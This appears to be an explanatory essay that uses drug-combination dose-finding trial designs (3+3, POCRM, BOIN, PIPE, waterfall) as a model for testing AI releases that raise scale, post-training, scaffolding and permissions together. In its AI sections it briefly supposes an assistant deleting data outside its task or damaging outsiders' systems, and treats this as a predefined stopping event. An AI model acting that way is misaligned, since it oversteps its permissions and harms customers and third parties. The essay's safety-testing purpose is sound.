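# Drug-combination dose-finding trials as a model for raising several dimensions of AI scaling at once

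## Drug-combination trials and the four axes of AI scaling

In a Phase I trial, investigators look for a dose of a drug that patients can tolerate. Cancer doctors often treat with two or three drugs together, and investigators testing such a combination must find doses that are safe together. Raising the dose of any one drug may cause harm, and nobody knows at the outset exactly what effects the drugs will have in combination. Statisticians have published designs for this search since the 1990s.

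AI developers face a similar problem. A new release may combine a larger model, different training, new software around the model and more freedom to act. Each change can add risk. A developer who makes all four at once cannot easily tell whether the combination is safe or, if it is not, which change made it unsafe. The trial designs offer a vocabulary and some search methods for this problem, though parts of both depend on facts about drugs and patients that do not hold for software.

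### Finding the dose of one drug

In a single-drug trial, investigators treat patients in small groups called cohorts. The first cohort receives a dose far below the highest dose they expect to be safe, and later cohorts receive higher doses, with the percentage increases getting smaller. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) describes a common schedule that raises the dose by 100%, then 67%, 50% and 40%, and by 33% at every step after that.

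Before enrolling the first patient, investigators define a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a harm serious enough to count against raising the dose. Jaki and colleagues define it as an adverse event that impairs the patient's usual activities and requires treatment. Investigators normally count only events in the first cycle of treatment, so the designs do not account for harms that appear late or build up slowly.

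They also fix the target rate, the probability of a DLT that the trial accepts. It is usually around 20–33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a guide for trial practitioners. The maximum tolerated dose is the dose whose DLT probability is closest to the target. Cancer trials accept rates as high as 30% for two reasons. Most participants have late-stage disease that other therapies have failed to control. Investigators also assume, especially for drugs that kill cells directly, that benefit rises with toxicity and therefore that the highest tolerable dose is the most effective.

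The usual way of moving between doses is the 3+3 rule:

1. Investigators treat three patients at a dose. If none has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
2. If two or three of them have a DLT, the escalation stops.
3. If exactly one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. One DLT among the six allows escalation, and any more stops it.

The maximum tolerated dose is the dose at which the trial stopped or the one below it, depending on the version of the rule. The rule fits on a card, and investigators can apply it without a statistician. They used it in 96.7% of Phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008, according to a count that Jaki and colleagues cite.

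The rule also distinguishes poorly between safe and toxic doses. If the true probability of a DLT at some dose is p, the rule allows escalation with probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The first term is the chance of no DLT in three patients, and the second is the chance of one DLT followed by three patients without any. This probability is 91% at p = 10% and 49% at p = 30%, a typical target. At p = 50% it is 17%, so about one time in six the next cohort gets a higher dose than one that already causes DLTs in half of patients.

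The trouble comes from testing so few patients. When one of three patients has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.8–90.6%, and with two of six it is still 4.3–77.7%. The rule also doesn't use the results from other doses. For these reasons, Jaki and colleagues recommend against it and prefer designs that pool the results from all doses in a statistical model.

### Adding a second drug

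With two drugs, the ladder of doses becomes a grid. In *Practical designs for phase I combination studies in oncology*, Wages, Ivanova and Marchenko describe a real trial that combined two small-molecule drugs for solid tumours at three doses each, with a target rate of 30%. The grid has nine cells, one for each combination of dose levels. In the usual notation, d₂₃ is the cell with drug A at its second level and drug B at its third. The grid below shows what can be said before the trial about the risk of each other cell relative to the middle cell, d₂₂.

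| | Drug B, 1,000 mg/day | Drug B, 1,250 mg/day | Drug B, 1,500 mg/day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A, 2.0 mg/day** | d₃₁: unknown | d₃₂: at least as risky | d₃₃: at least as risky |
| **Drug A, 1.5 mg/day** | d₂₁: no riskier | d₂₂: the reference cell | d₂₃: at least as risky |
| **Drug A, 1.0 mg/day** | d₁₁: no riskier | d₁₂: no riskier | d₁₃: unknown |

The known entries depend on one assumption, monotonicity, which means that raising the dose of one drug while the other stays fixed never lowers the risk. If pᵢⱼ is the DLT probability in cell dᵢⱼ, then pᵢⱼ ≤ pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ and pᵢⱼ ≤ pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁. Wages and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that investigators have already studied each drug carefully on its own.

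Monotonicity can't determine which of two cells is more toxic when one has more of one drug and less of the other. Cell d₁₃ has less of drug A than d₂₂ and more of drug B, so the net effect depends on which drug does more damage at those doses. *The Ci3+3 Design for Dual-Agent Combination Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) states that the order of two cells (i₁, j₁) and (i₂, j₂) is unknown whenever (i₁ − i₂)(j₁ − j₂) < 0. A 3×3 grid contains 36 pairs of cells, of which monotonicity ranks 27 and leaves nine unranked. Statisticians call this a partial order, whereas the doses of a single drug form a complete order, in which every pair has a known ranking.

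The gap matters from the second cohort on. If the first patients tolerate d₁₁, the next cohort could receive d₁₂ or d₂₁, and nobody knows which is safer. Investigators do not usually avoid the choice by raising both drugs at once to d₂₂, because the rules of most trials forbid skipping untested doses. Every escalation therefore requires choosing which drug to raise, and the search algorithms for combinations exist largely to make that choice well.

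A second drug also changes what the trial is looking for, because risk can cross the target at many combinations instead of at a single dose. Take a hypothetical grid with a 30% target, in which the DLT probabilities are 5%, 12% and 30% along the lowest row, 15%, 30% and 45% along the middle row, and 30%, 48% and 60% along the top row. Risk rises with the dose of either drug. Three cells, d₁₃, d₂₂ and d₃₁, are exactly at the target, so each is a maximum tolerated combination. They lie on a diagonal, with the safer cells on one side and the more dangerous ones on the other. If the doses could vary continuously, the points at 30% would form a curve called the maximum tolerated contour.

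The contour's location is hard to predict from single-drug trials. *A clinical phase I dose-finding design with adaptive shrinking boundaries* explains that the tolerable combination may differ from the pair of individual maximum tolerated doses, because the drugs may strengthen or weaken each other's effects. At the end of a trial, investigators can select one cell on the contour or several. These cells carry equal risk, but one may shrink more tumours than another, so a trial that reports only the first tolerable cell it reaches can miss a better one.

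### A swapped pair: nivolumab and ipilimumab

The cancer antibodies ipilimumab and nivolumab illustrate the grid. Ipilimumab blocks the protein CTLA-4 and nivolumab blocks PD-1, both of which normally hold back the immune system's T cells. The review *Cancer Immunotherapy Dosing* reports that neither drug reached a maximum tolerated dose when tested alone, at up to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight for nivolumab and 20 mg/kg for ipilimumab. In combination, they reached that limit at much lower doses.

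Callahan, Postow and Wolchok (2015), in *CTLA-4 and PD-1 Pathway Blockade*, describe the first trial of the pair, in patients with advanced melanoma. The two drugs' dose levels make a grid of six cells, of which the investigators tested four:

| | Nivolumab 0.3 mg/kg | Nivolumab 1 mg/kg | Nivolumab 3 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ipilimumab 3 mg/kg** | acceptable | acceptable | over the limit |
| **Ipilimumab 1 mg/kg** | not tested | not tested | acceptable |

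At 3 mg/kg of both drugs, three of six patients had severe rises in lipase, a digestive enzyme, that lasted three weeks or more. This was more adverse events than the protocol allowed, so the trial's report, *Nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma* (2013), gives nivolumab at 1 mg/kg with ipilimumab at 3 mg/kg as the maximum doses with acceptable toxicity.

Yet the cell with the doses swapped, nivolumab at 3 mg/kg and ipilimumab at 1 mg/kg, was also acceptable. Both regimens contain 4 mg/kg of antibody in total, but one has more nivolumab and less ipilimumab than the other, so they cannot be ranked by monotonicity. The small Phase I cohorts did not provide a clear ranking either. The escalation had mostly held ipilimumab at 3 mg/kg and raised nivolumab, and the regimen that regulators approved for melanoma in 2016, 1 mg/kg of nivolumab with 3 mg/kg of ipilimumab, lies on that row.

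Larger studies then compared the two directly. In a kidney-cancer trial that Callahan and colleagues summarise, severe treatment-related events (grades 3 and 4 on the usual five-grade scale) occurred in 14 of 23 patients on the approved doses and 6 of 21 on the swapped ones. The decisive test, CheckMate 511, randomly assigned 360 melanoma patients to the two regimens and followed them for at least a year. *Evaluation of Two Dosing Regimens for Nivolumab in Combination With Ipilimumab*, by Lebbé, Meyer and colleagues, reports treatment-related events of grades 3 to 5 in 48% of patients on the approved doses and 34% on the swapped doses (P = .006). The ASCO Post, an oncology newspaper, reported that with the swapped doses severe liver events fell from 16.3% to 7.2%, gut events from 10.7% to 6.1% and hormonal events from 7.3% to 2.8%. Severe side effects led 27.5% of patients to stop the approved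 regimen and 16.7% to stop the swapped one.

These percentages count severe events over the whole follow-up, not only the first cycle, so they are not DLT rates. They do show how much evidence it can take to rank two cells when monotonicity doesn't determine their order. Six patients were enough to rule out the cell with both drugs at 3 mg/kg, but Lebbé and colleagues needed 180 patients in each group to show that one of the two neighbouring cells was safer.

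The comparison of benefits is less settled. In CheckMate 511, tumours shrank in 50.6% of patients on the approved doses and 45.6% on the swapped doses, but the investigators had not designed the trial to prove the two equally effective. A later study of ordinary clinical practice, *Evaluation of the flipped dose NIVO3+IPI1 in patients with advanced unresectable melanoma*, found a higher response rate on the swapped doses, 48.8% against 36.9%. Severe immune-related events were less common on the swapped doses, 30.6% against 51.1%, which agrees with CheckMate 511. The later study was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the result.

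### Four things an AI developer can raise

Four axes of an AI system matter here as counterparts of the two drugs. An axis is something that a developer can increase separately. A programming assistant can illustrate all four.

**Scale** is the size of the model's pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text and other data. Developers measure it mainly in computation. The assistant moves up this axis when its developer replaces the underlying model with one that took ten times as much computation to pretrain.

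**Post-training** is the training that follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. For example, the developer might give the same pretrained model a further round of reinforcement learning that rewards it each time its code passes a set of tests.

**Scaffolding** is the software around the model: its prompts, memory and tools, and the loop that calls it. The assistant moves up this axis when a programmer adds a notebook that persists between sessions and a loop that calls the model again after each error.

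**Permissions** are what the system may do without asking. Even if its model and tools stay the same, an assistant gains permissions when its owner lets it run commands and change a live database without an approval step.

Of the four axes, scale is the most like a dose, because a developer can state it as a number and put any two pretraining runs in order. Permissions are a list, and two lists can't always be ordered. If one assistant may reach the internet but not change files, and another the reverse, neither has strictly more freedom. Post-training is even harder to order. Developers use it both to make models more capable and to make them refuse dangerous requests, so more of it can raise or lower risk. Whether risk rises monotonically along any of the four axes has to be measured.

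Suppose a developer nonetheless settles on three ordered levels for each axis. Four axes then give 81 cells and 3,240 pairs of cells. Even if monotonicity holds throughout, it ranks only 1,215 of those pairs and leaves 2,025 (62.5%) unranked, compared with 25% in the two-drug grid. There are also four possible single steps up from the lowest cell, compared with two in a two-drug trial. A release that raises all four axes at once skips all the intermediate cells, which combination trials usually forbid.

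### What carries over from the clinic

Most comparisons between AI developers and drug companies concern the licensing of products. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, trace calls for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, called for one before Congress in 2023. Other proposals would require licences to develop models, deploy them or run large data centres. A federal advisory committee asked for a system for reporting harmful events and cited the FDA's as a reference point.

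Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's approach would transfer to AI in a simple form. It works for drugs partly because the product is an identifiable molecule and regulators mostly know which harms to look for and can assign probabilities to them. They argue that for the most advanced AI systems, even the product is difficult to define, and the uncertainty about harms is deeper. The risks may also spread from one place to another, and many different actors help build and run a system.

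*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, estimates that drug companies spend 50–90% of their development budgets on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. Both figures are rough, and the AI one rests partly on reports from industry insiders. The essay's more useful proposal is to size AI safety tests the way statisticians size clinical trials. If 3,000 independent teams try to draw a dangerous capability out of a model and all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one such team in 1,000 would succeed. This is because, at a true success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At $1 million an attempt, the essay's figure for a well-funded group, the test would cost about $3 billion, roughly 100 times as much as a large drug trial.

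That proposal resembles a late-stage trial, which tests one finished product on many subjects. Dose-finding comes earlier, when the developer has not yet decided how far to raise each component. The table below extends the comparison to dose-finding. It is inferred from the trial literature, and none of its rows comes from a published AI protocol.

| Trial term | AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
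| Cell: one dose of each drug | One model with one course of post-training, one scaffold and one set of permissions | Close |
| Cohort: often three patients | A batch of test runs in one cell | Loose |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Stopping event: a behaviour, defined in advance, that halts further increases | Loose |
| Target rate: often about 30% | The accepted probability of a stopping event | Poor |

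The concept of a cell applies to AI almost unchanged, and it partly solves the problem of defining the product. A test result applies only to a model with a particular scaffold and permissions, and changing any of them creates a new cell whose risk the old result does not establish. The essay on drug companies makes a similar point, that drugmakers must repeat their tests if the product or its intended use changes.

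The analogy is weaker for cohorts. Patients differ in age, genes and general health, so investigators can learn something, however imprecise, about later patients from the harm in a cohort. Test runs of one assistant all share the same model and flaws. A developer can repeat them thousands of times at little cost, but a thousand runs on ten tasks mainly give information about those ten tasks. Software has the advantage that a developer can test a cell that is probably dangerous in an isolated environment, with simulated databases and no real users, whereas no ethical trial could give patients a dose that investigators expect to be toxic. The usefulness of such a test depends on how closely the simulation matches real use.

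A stopping event, like a DLT, is defined in writing before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer who sees something alarming can decide afterwards that it was not serious enough to count. For the assistant, the definition might be any attempt to delete data outside its assigned task. Stopping events may be harder to detect than DLTs, though. A DLT harms a patient who is already under medical supervision, whereas an assistant may damage the systems of an outsider who took no part in the test, and the damage may go unnoticed for some time.

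The target rate is the part of the trial design that fits AI scaling worst. Cancer patients accept a 30% chance of serious harm because a higher dose may also help them more, but no similar trade-off justifies an assistant destroying a customer's records. A developer would want a far lower limit, perhaps the 1 in 1,000 that the physician's essay uses, and the 3+3 rule is close to useless at that level. Under that rule, a cell with a 5% chance of a stopping event in each run, fifty times the limit, would pass 97% of the time.

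## How a joint search chooses the next combination

After each cohort in a combination trial, investigators must choose the dose combination for the next patients. Statisticians have written many rules for this choice. The five below differ mainly in how much of the dose grid they search and in whether a result at one combination changes the estimates for the others.

### Holding one drug fixed

The simplest methods avoid searching the whole grid. Investigators can fix drug B at one dose and apply the 3+3 rule to drug A, or they can choose in advance a single path on which every step raises one drug, such as d₁₁ → d₂₁ → d₂₂ → d₃₂ → d₃₃. Under monotonicity, toxicity rises with each step on this path, so a single-drug rule works there unchanged. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* (Barnett, George and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which fewer than 5% of cancer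 combination trials from 2011 to 2013 used anything other than simple rules of the 3+3 family.

Following a single escalation path leaves some dose combinations untested. In a 3×3 grid, holding one drug at a fixed dose leaves out six of the nine combinations, and even the longest path misses four. *A Bayesian Adaptive Design for Combination of Three Drugs* describes a pancreatic cancer trial with three doses of one drug and two doses of each of two others, in which the investigators used the 3+3 rule to escalate through combinations in a predetermined order.

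A trial that fixes one drug's dose can miss other tolerable combinations. In a breast cancer trial of neratinib and temsirolimus, two drugs that block growth signals in cancer cells, investigators held neratinib at 240 mg a day and raised the weekly dose of temsirolimus by the 3+3 rule. The maximum tolerated combination was 240 mg of neratinib with 8 mg of temsirolimus, according to BioCentury's trade-press report *Oral neratinib*. Because the investigators never lowered neratinib, they could not learn that patients would tolerate much more temsirolimus with a little less neratinib, as another group found by searching the grid.

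### Why most designs forbid diagonal steps

A search of the whole grid needs a rule about which moves are allowed. From d₂₂, the next cohort may usually stay there or move to a cell in which one drug is one level higher or lower. Barnett and colleagues compared five designs under a common set of rules, and none allowed a cohort to move diagonally upward, such as from d₂₂ to d₃₃, or to skip a level of either drug.

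In the hypothetical grid with three tolerated combinations, a diagonal step from d₁₁ would raise the DLT probability from 5% to 30%, whereas increasing only one drug by one level would take it to 15% at most. Under monotonicity, d₂₂ is at least as toxic as d₂₁, so if d₂₁ proves too toxic, investigators can rule out d₂₂ before anyone receives it. A clean result at d₂₁ is weaker evidence about d₂₂, because it sets no upper limit on the risk there, where the drugs may interact. If a cohort goes straight to d₂₂ and has DLTs, investigators cannot tell which drug to reduce.

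Some designs relax the ban on raising both drugs at once. *A product of independent beta probabilities dose escalation design* (Mander and Sweeting, 2015) introduced PIPE, which in its original form lets both doses rise together during the first few cohorts, until the search nears the estimated limit. Some designs also let a cohort receive more of one drug and less of the other than the previous cohort, although the effect on risk is unknown in advance.

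### Ranking the cells: POCRM

The partial-ordering continual reassessment method (POCRM) extends a single-drug design, the continual reassessment method, which works as follows:

1. Before the trial, investigators write down a guessed DLT probability for each dose, rising with the dose. Statisticians call this list the skeleton.
2. They assume that the true probability at a dose is αᵃ, where α is the guess and a is a single unknown number. This is the working model. If a = 1, the guesses stand. A smaller a raises all of them and a larger a lowers them.
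3. After each cohort, they find the value of a that makes all the results so far most probable.
4. The next cohort receives the dose whose estimated probability is closest to the target.

In a grid, the partial order leaves open which cell should get which guess. POCRM therefore starts from several candidate orderings. An ordering ranks all the cells from least to most toxic without contradicting monotonicity. For each ordering m, the investigators assign the skeleton to the cells in that order, fit its own value of a, and record the likelihood L, the probability of the observed results under the fitted model. With τ as the prior weight on an ordering, the updated weight is

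wₘ = τₘLₘ / (τ₁L₁ + τ₂L₂ + … + τ_M L_M)

The ordering with the greatest weight supplies the estimates for every cell, and the next cohort goes to the cell closest to the target.

A 2×2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. It has two possible orderings, one with d₂₁ safer than d₁₂ and one with the reverse. Suppose the target DLT rate is 30%, the skeleton is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the two orderings start with equal weight. Suppose also that three patients have been treated at each of three combinations, with no DLTs at d₁₁, none at d₂₁ and two at d₁₂.

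| | d₁₁ | d₂₁ | d₁₂ | d₂₂ | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DLTs observed** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | untested | | |
| **Estimates if d₂₁ is safer (a = 1.02)** | 10% | 19% | 29% | 39% | 0.0235 | 74% |
| **Estimates if d₁₂ is safer (a = 0.92)** | 12% | 33% | 23% | 43% | 0.0082 | 26% |

The method selects the first ordering, under which d₁₂ has the estimated DLT rate closest to 30%. The next cohort therefore returns to d₁₂, even though two of three patients there have just had DLTs. The working model has only one adjustable number, which moves all four estimates together, so the six patients without DLTs in other cells lower the estimate for d₁₂. Pooling results this way is the method's main strength when the skeleton is roughly right, but it is also why designers add a separate rule against overdosing.

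POCRM cannot use its model at first, because the model cannot be fitted until at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not. In the version that Wages and colleagues tested, patients enter one at a time and the dose rises by single steps, with a random choice between the two combinations above, until the first DLT. After that there is no limit on skipping levels. One of their simulated trials moved from d₁₃ to d₃₁, two levels down in one drug and two up in the other.

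Using only the ordering with the most weight can also make estimates jump. In the example, the estimate for d₂₁ is 19% under one ordering and 33% under the other. If new results changed which ordering had the most weight, the estimate could jump by about 14 points, perhaps after a result that should have moved it the other way. Kovačević, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods*, found such jumps and argue that they undermine clinicians' trust in the design. Their method instead averages the full probability distributions from all the candidate orderings, using each ordering's weight, which also gives the uncertainty around the estimate. In the example, a weighted average of just the point estimates gives 23% for d₂₁.

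### Counting the orderings

The number of possible orderings grows far faster than the number of cells. With three doses of drug A and two of drug B, there are five:

- d₁₁ → d₁₂ → d₂₁ → d₂₂ → d₃₁ → d₃₂
- d₁₁ → d₁₂ → d₂₁ → d₃₁ → d₂₂ → d₃₂
- d₁₁ → d₂₁ → d₁₂ → d₂₂ → d₃₁ → d₃₂
- d₁₁ → d₂₁ → d₁₂ → d₃₁ → d₂₂ → d₃₂
- d₁₁ → d₂₁ → d₃₁ → d₁₂ → d₂₂ → d₃₂

For two drugs, an exact formula gives the number of orderings. Each cell has a number h, which counts the cell itself, the cells to its right in the same row and the cells above it in the same column. The number of orderings is the factorial of the number of cells divided by the product of all the h values. A 3×3 grid has 9! / (5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 362,880 / 8,640 = 42 orderings, and a 4×4 grid has 24,024.

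Adding drugs makes the number of possible orderings grow faster. Three drugs at two levels each have eight cells but 48 orderings. Four drugs at two levels have 16 cells, as would four AI axes with one lower and one higher setting each. Each cell then corresponds to the set of axes that have been raised, and an ordering must place every set after all the smaller sets it contains. OEIS's *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 1,680,384 orderings for four axes and about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ for five.

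POCRM uses very few of the possible orderings. Wages and colleagues recommend six to nine, and the usual six run through the grid by rows, by columns and along the diagonals in four different ways. Such a small set can work because the ranking does not have to be right everywhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* that, with a suitable skeleton, the search finds the right cell in the long run if at least one candidate ordering places all the cells that are truly safer than the target cell before it and all the others after it. The ordering can be wrong within either group without affecting this result.

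The usual six orderings do not always meet the condition. In a 3×3 grid, all six put the centre cell d₂₂ in fifth place, after one of the two corners d₁₃ and d₃₁. Suppose d₂₂ is the target and both corners are more toxic. Only d₁₁, d₁₂ and d₂₁ are then safer, so d₂₂ belongs in fourth place, where none of the six puts it. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (Chen and Mozgunov, 2024) reports a simulation of such a case, in which the usual six picked the centre cell only 58% as often as a theoretical benchmark did. Adding patients would not have fixed this. Six other orderings, chosen using the condition, matched the benchmark in that case.

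A longer list of orderings would be safer in principle, but clinicians have to read every ordering and understand how it differs from the rest. Chen and colleagues also ran into a computing limit when they tried to list every ordering for three drugs at two, three and four levels. A laptop produced about two million in 45 minutes and then ran out of memory. Their alternative builds a short list that meets the condition without generating the full one. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that used POCRM beyond two drugs, varying the treatment schedule as well as the doses.

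### Comparing one cell with the target: BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) needs no orderings. After each cohort, investigators compare the share of all patients treated so far at the current combination who had a DLT with two boundaries fixed before the trial. They raise the dose of one drug if the share is at or below the lower boundary λₑ, and lower the dose of one drug if it is above the upper boundary λ_d. Otherwise, the next cohort receives the same combination.

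The boundaries depend on three toxicity rates: the target φ, a lower rate φ₁ at which the dose is considered too weak, and a higher rate φ₂ at which it is considered clearly too toxic.

λₑ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

λ_d = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

Wages and colleagues give default values of φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ. With a 30% target, these are 18% and 42%, so the lower boundary is λₑ = 0.158/0.669 = 0.236 and the upper boundary is λ_d = 0.188/0.525 = 0.359. An observed rate of 0.236 supports true rates of 18% and 30% equally, and any lower rate favours 18%. Likewise, an observed rate of 0.359 supports 30% and 42% equally.

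When one drug's dose has to go up or down, two neighbouring cells may be eligible. For each, the investigators calculate the probability that its true DLT rate lies between the two boundaries, starting from a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The cell with the higher probability gets the next cohort, and a random draw breaks ties. An untested cell always has a probability of 0.359 − 0.236, or about 12%.

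The table follows four cohorts of three through a 3×3 grid.

| Cohort | Cell | DLTs in cohort | Total in cell | Rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁₁ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Below 0.236, so go up. d₂₁ and d₁₂ tie at 12%, and the draw picks d₂₁. |
| 2 | d₂₁ | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 | Between the boundaries, so stay. |
| 3 | d₂₁ | 0 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 0.167 | Below 0.236, so go up. d₃₁ and d₂₂ tie at 12%, and the draw picks d₂₂. |
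| 4 | d₂₂ | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | Above 0.359, so go down. |

The step down from d₂₂ could lead to d₂₁ or d₁₂. Nobody has tested d₁₂, so the flat prior gives a 12% probability that its DLT rate is between 0.236 and 0.359. For d₂₁, one DLT in six patients updates the flat prior to a Beta(2, 6) distribution, which gives a 26% probability for the same range. The fifth cohort therefore returns to d₂₁.

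A separate overdose rule applies. With two DLTs in three patients, the distribution for the DLT rate at d₂₂ is Beta(3, 2), and the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is 1 − (4 × 0.3³ − 3 × 0.3⁴) = 0.916. Barnett and colleagues set the limit on this probability at 0.84 for their trials of 36 patients. Since 0.916 is above that limit, the rule closes d₂₂ for the rest of the trial, along with d₂₃, d₃₂ and d₃₃, which are at least as toxic under monotonicity. Results from three patients are therefore enough to close four of the nine combinations. With a limit of 0.95, all four would have stayed open.

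The rest of the trial depends heavily on the results at d₂₁. If the fifth cohort has no DLTs or one, the total there becomes one or two in nine, both below 0.236, and the next cohort goes to d₃₁, the only higher combination still open. With two DLTs, the total would be three in nine and the search would stay at d₂₁. With three, it would move down to d₁₁, and it can reach d₁₂ and d₁₃ only by returning there. An unlucky draw after the first cohort can therefore leave half the grid unexplored for a long time.

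Because the rule uses the running total, it can also raise the dose immediately after a DLT. In a trial that Wages and colleagues simulated with cohorts of one patient, the 22nd patient had a DLT at d₂₂, the second among the nine patients treated there, and the next patient received a higher dose. Clinicians may find that hard to accept, although the overall DLT rate justified it.

When the trial ends, investigators smooth the observed rates by isotonic regression, which adjusts them as little as possible so that they never fall as a dose rises. They then select the cell whose smoothed rate is closest to the target. If the trial in the table stopped after its 12 patients, the rates of 0, 0.167 and 0.667 would need no smoothing, and investigators would select d₂₁.

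### Drawing the contour: PIPE and the waterfall design

PIPE estimates the maximum tolerated contour instead of a single cell. On a grid of fixed doses, the contour is the line between cells at or below the target and cells above it. The investigators use each cell's own prior and results to calculate p, the probability that its true toxicity rate is at or below the target. They consider every contour that respects monotonicity. A 3×3 grid has only 20 of these, out of 512 ways to divide nine cells in two. A contour's score is the product, over all cells, of p for cells on its safe side and 1 − p for cells on its toxic side.

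Scoring the nine patients in the POCRM example this way, with a flat prior and a 30% target, gives p = 0.76 at d₁₁ and d₂₁, 0.08 at d₁₂, and 0.30 at d₂₂, which is untested. A 2×2 grid has six possible contours.

| Cells on the toxic side | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.014 |
| d₂₂ | 0.034 |
| d₂₁, d₂₂ | 0.011 |
| d₁₂, d₂₂ | 0.370 |
| d₁₂, d₂₁, d₂₂ | 0.117 |
| All four | 0.037 |

The most likely contour puts d₁₁ and d₂₁ on the safe side. The two cells nearest to it are d₂₁, just below, and d₁₂, just above. The basic rule allows either for the next cohort and favours the one that has had fewer patients. As a safety limit, Mander and Sweeting also exclude any cell whose probability of lying on the toxic side, averaged over all the contours, is 0.8 or more. For d₁₂ this probability is 0.524/0.583, or about 0.90, so the next cohort goes to d₂₁.

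POCRM sent the same cohort to d₁₂. If the last patients had been at d₁₂, BOIN would send the cohort down to d₁₁, the only neighbour below. The three designs choose three different cells from the same nine results because they make different assumptions about how much can be inferred about one cell from a result in another.

PIPE can assign patients to cells above the contour. The contour moves only when a patient below it has a DLT or a patient above it does not, so testing only below it could leave a misplaced contour where it was. At the end of the trial, investigators can take forward every tested cell just below the contour. In Mander and Sweeting's simulations this was usually two or three cells, whereas a model-based design for finding a single cell recommended, on average, one or none.

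The waterfall design finds the contour by dividing the grid into sequences of doses, each tested in its own sub-trial. On a 3×3 grid, the first sub-trial runs up the left-hand column and along the top row: d₁₁, d₂₁, d₃₁, d₃₂, d₃₃. Under monotonicity, toxicity rises along this path, so investigators can use a single-drug design, usually the single-drug form of BOIN. The second sub-trial covers d₂₂ and d₂₃, and the third covers d₁₂ and d₁₃. The result of each sub-trial determines which one comes next.

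In the hypothetical grid, the first ladder has DLT probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 48% and 60%, so an error-free search would settle on d₃₁. The second sub-trial, in the next row down, starts at d₂₂, where the probability is 30%, and the last reaches 30% at d₁₃. These three combinations make up the whole contour. If the first ladder had stopped at d₂₁, the second sub-trial would be unnecessary, because d₂₂ and d₂₃ are more toxic than d₂₁, and the search would move straight to d₁₂.

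*An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* notes that finding a contour takes more patients than finding one cell. Barnett and colleagues assigned six of their 12 cohorts to the first sub-trial and three to each of the other two. *Great Wall*, a design published in 2025, also cuts the grid into ladders, which it uses to discard overly toxic combinations before comparing the rest on tumour response and survival time.

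### Two answers for neratinib and temsirolimus

In the second neratinib trial, Gandhi and colleagues treated 60 patients with solid tumours on 12 of 16 possible combinations to estimate the toxicity contour. According to Wages and colleagues, the trial used Ivanova and Wang's 2004 method, an up-and-down rule for two drugs that relies on isotonic regression. Ten patients had DLTs, which were diarrhoea in four cases.

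The trial identified two maximum tolerated combinations: 200 mg of neratinib with 25 mg of temsirolimus, and 160 mg with 50 mg. Monotonicity does not determine which is more toxic, because each has a higher dose of one drug and a lower dose of the other. An earlier trial could not have found either combination because it fixed neratinib at 240 mg, and it stopped at 8 mg of temsirolimus. The three results look like points on one toxicity contour, with the tolerable dose of temsirolimus rising as neratinib falls. However, the trials enrolled different patients and used different rules, so the three points do not establish the contour's shape.

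The limit in the fixed-dose trial also depended on more than dose. The EU Clinical Trials Register lists a later aim of raising temsirolimus to 15 mg with a revised regimen to prevent diarrhoea. Better control of one side effect may move the whole contour, so a joint search has to hold supportive care constant or treat it as another axis.

### A release that changes two axes

Suppose the next version of the programming assistant adds a notebook that persists between sessions and drops the approval step for changes to a live database. If the first index is scaffolding and the second is permissions, the current version is d₁₁ and the planned release is d₂₂. Adding only the notebook gives d₂₁, and removing only the approval step gives d₁₂. Statisticians wrote these rules for drugs, so the table is an inference about how they would apply to AI systems.

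| Rule | What the developer would test | What the search would give |
|---|---|---|
| One axis fixed, 3+3 on the other | The notebook, with approvals kept throughout | One configuration, and no evidence about dropping approvals |
| POCRM | One single change first. After the first stopping event, results anywhere revise the estimates for all four cells | The configuration with estimated risk closest to the accepted rate |
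| BOIN | One single change, then both together if the observed rate is low enough | One configuration |
| PIPE | Configurations on both sides of the estimated boundary | Possibly two acceptable releases, d₂₁ and d₁₂ |
| Waterfall | Rising permissions with the new scaffold, then with the old one | The widest acceptable permissions for each scaffold |

All of these rules except the original form of PIPE would require the developer to try at least one of the single changes before testing d₂₂. A trial team tosses a coin between d₂₁ and d₁₂ because it has few patients, but a developer can test both. The waterfall result would probably be the most useful in daily operation, because an engineer who swaps one scaffold for another needs to know which permissions to withdraw.

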